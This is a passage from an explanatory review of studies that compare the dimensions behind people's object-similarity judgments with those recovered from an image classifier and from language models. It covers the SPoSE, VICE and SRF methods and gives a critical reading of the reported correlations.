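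The 2019 version had 49 dimensions. To check that they were meaningful, the researchers tried to predict each one from named features of the objects, such as whether something is an animal. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58. A larger set of human choices later gave 66 dimensions.

Different random starts still lead to somewhat different dimensions. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) made the results more reproducible by starting from the assumption that most values are close to zero and estimating how uncertain each value is. This is the method that came close to the noise ceiling on THINGS.

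### People and an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave a vision network the same odd-one-out task as people. The human data were the 4.7 million choices on THINGS, and the network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They showed it 13 pictures of each of the 1,854 objects, took its activations from the layer before the output, and used dot products instead of cosines to pick the odd one out in 20 million random triplets.

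They then applied VICE to both sets of choices and got 68 human dimensions and 70 network dimensions. Each set captured more than 80% of the variance in its own system's similarities. They paired each human dimension with the network dimension it correlated with most, once allowing several human dimensions to share a partner and once requiring a different partner for each. A few pairs reached correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest.

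The correlation between the two systems' overall similarity tables was 0.55. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95% of this agreement, so it did not come from just a few good matches.

Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), a mix of the two, or unclear. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had many more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP. In VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers.

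Mahner and colleagues checked these ratings using vectors for the objects' names, learned from text alone. Such vectors should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. The vectors distinguished semantic from visual dimensions in the human data with up to 90% accuracy, so the ratings reflected more than the experts' personal judgment.

The difference might also have come from the instructions, since participants were asked to judge the object, while the network processed the whole image. Mahner and colleagues therefore gave 300 triplets to new participants, telling some to focus on the object and others on the whole image. Agreement between the two groups (0.872) was about the same as agreement within the object group (0.874).

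A harder problem is that the simulated choices depend on the scale of the coordinates, which the network's classifications don't fix at this layer. The visual bias therefore describes the network's geometry after training and doesn't show that the network lacks semantic information. The linear maps that improved other models' agreement with people suggest that such information is often present but has too little weight.

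Even the best-matched dimensions differed in what they covered. In one pair related to animals, the human dimension had consistently high values for animals, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Another pair seemed to represent "string" in both systems, but the network's dimension also included other things, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

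Standard interpretability methods had not revealed these differences. Mahner and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that drove each network dimension, generated images to maximise it, and altered the colour, shape or background of existing photographs. The results largely fitted the dimensions' labels. Only the object-by-object comparison with people showed that some dimensions matched their labels less well than these results suggested.

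To see which dimensions drove the choices, they removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of the chosen answer changed. Across 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for the network. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network gave the same answer but relied on different dimensions, as with the strawberry and the tomato.

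### People and language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two chatbots the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and short descriptions of the three objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the pictures. Both models are now long out of date. Du and colleagues used SPoSE to derive dimensions from each model's answers, kept the top 66 and compared them with the 66 human ones:

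| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions matching a human one (r > 0.4) | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

Relative to the chance level of 33.3%, the dimensions capture 91% of what is predictable in people's choices but only about 74% of what is predictable in either model's. Comparing dimensions therefore leaves out more of the models' behaviour than of people's.

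The matches are well above chance. If the objects were shuffled at random, correlations over 1,854 objects would have a standard deviation of 0.023, and the highest of 66 would be about 0.07. But two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, so Du and colleagues go too far in saying that they "strongly correlate". They also report that people and both models share 38 dimensions, but they use a correlation threshold of 0.2, or 4% of the variance.

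Dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport appeared in all three systems. Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, and for some shapes, such as tubular. Only the models had dimensions for certain narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise vegetables, but may treat them as part of a broader food dimension when making their choices.

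When a model splits one human dimension into two, the cosine falls even if no information is lost. Suppose a human food dimension has the value 1 for ten fruits and ten vegetables, while a model has one dimension for the fruits and another for the vegetables. The human dimension has a cosine of 10/√(20 × 10) = 0.71 with each of them, although their sum reproduces it exactly. One-to-one matching would produce one mediocre match and count the other dimension as found only in the model. Du and colleagues found a split of this kind in Gemini, where the human "fluid-related" dimension corresponded to one dimension for fluids and another for containers. They also found that the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" were merged into "insect-related".

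Mahner and colleagues and Du and colleagues both found that people and models share many recognisable dimensions but match only partially. Both studies used the same human choices, so they don't provide independent evidence about people. Their models differed from people in opposite directions, with VGG-16 more visual and the two chatbots more semantic.

Part of the reason is surely the models' input. A name and a short description often leave out an object's colour, and Du and colleagues found that a language model agreed better with people when it was given descriptions of the particular image. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimensions for red or black, so missing visual input can't be the whole explanation.

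Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap when they compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. They used dimensions that already had names, so they did not need to match dimensions between the two. Agreement was highest on dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement, lower on sensory dimensions and lowest on movement dimensions. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual dimensions.

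The two comparisons also differ in that Mahner's team used a network's internal activations, while Du's team used models' answers. Activations and answers can give different results within one model. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images and text, Du and colleagues built one similarity table from its answers and another from the cosines between its internal vectors. The correlation between the two tables was only 0.38. The answer table had a correlation of 0.70 with the human table, and the cosine table had one of 0.42. The internal vectors came from the model's image encoder alone, so the rest of the model may have supplied some of the semantic knowledge behind the answers. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two tables matched the human table about equally well (0.51 and 0.49).

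### What an overall score hides

A model might represent a dog as closer to a cow than to a car because dogs and cows are alive, because they are natural, or because they have similar shapes. A similarity table adds these reasons together into one number for each pair of objects. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SRF, for separating them. SRF fits a matrix W of non-negative numbers, with one row per object and one column per dimension, so that WWᵀ is as close as possible to the table. To choose the number of dimensions, it hides some of the table's entries and checks how well W predicts them with each candidate number.

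SRF works on any non-negative similarity table, whether it comes from choices, brain recordings or a network's activations. In simulations with known dimensions, it recovered them well when each object belonged to only a few of them, and less well when the dimensions overlapped heavily.

Separating the dimensions also makes it easier to test for a particular property. To test whether a system represents size with RSA, a researcher compares a table based on size alone with the system's whole table. If size accounts for little of the variance, the other properties and the noise hide it. Mahner and colleagues instead compared each property with the SRF dimension that matched it best, and used separate data to choose the match and to test it. In simulations, this method detected real properties at noise levels where RSA missed them, and its advantage was greatest for properties that contributed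 little variance.

An overall score also combines dimensions that many systems share with dimensions found in only one model. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, raters looked at the images with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred across models, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Yet the rare dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarity table as the common ones. Two models can therefore get a mediocre score because they share the interpretable dimensions but not the rest, or because they match only loosely on everything.
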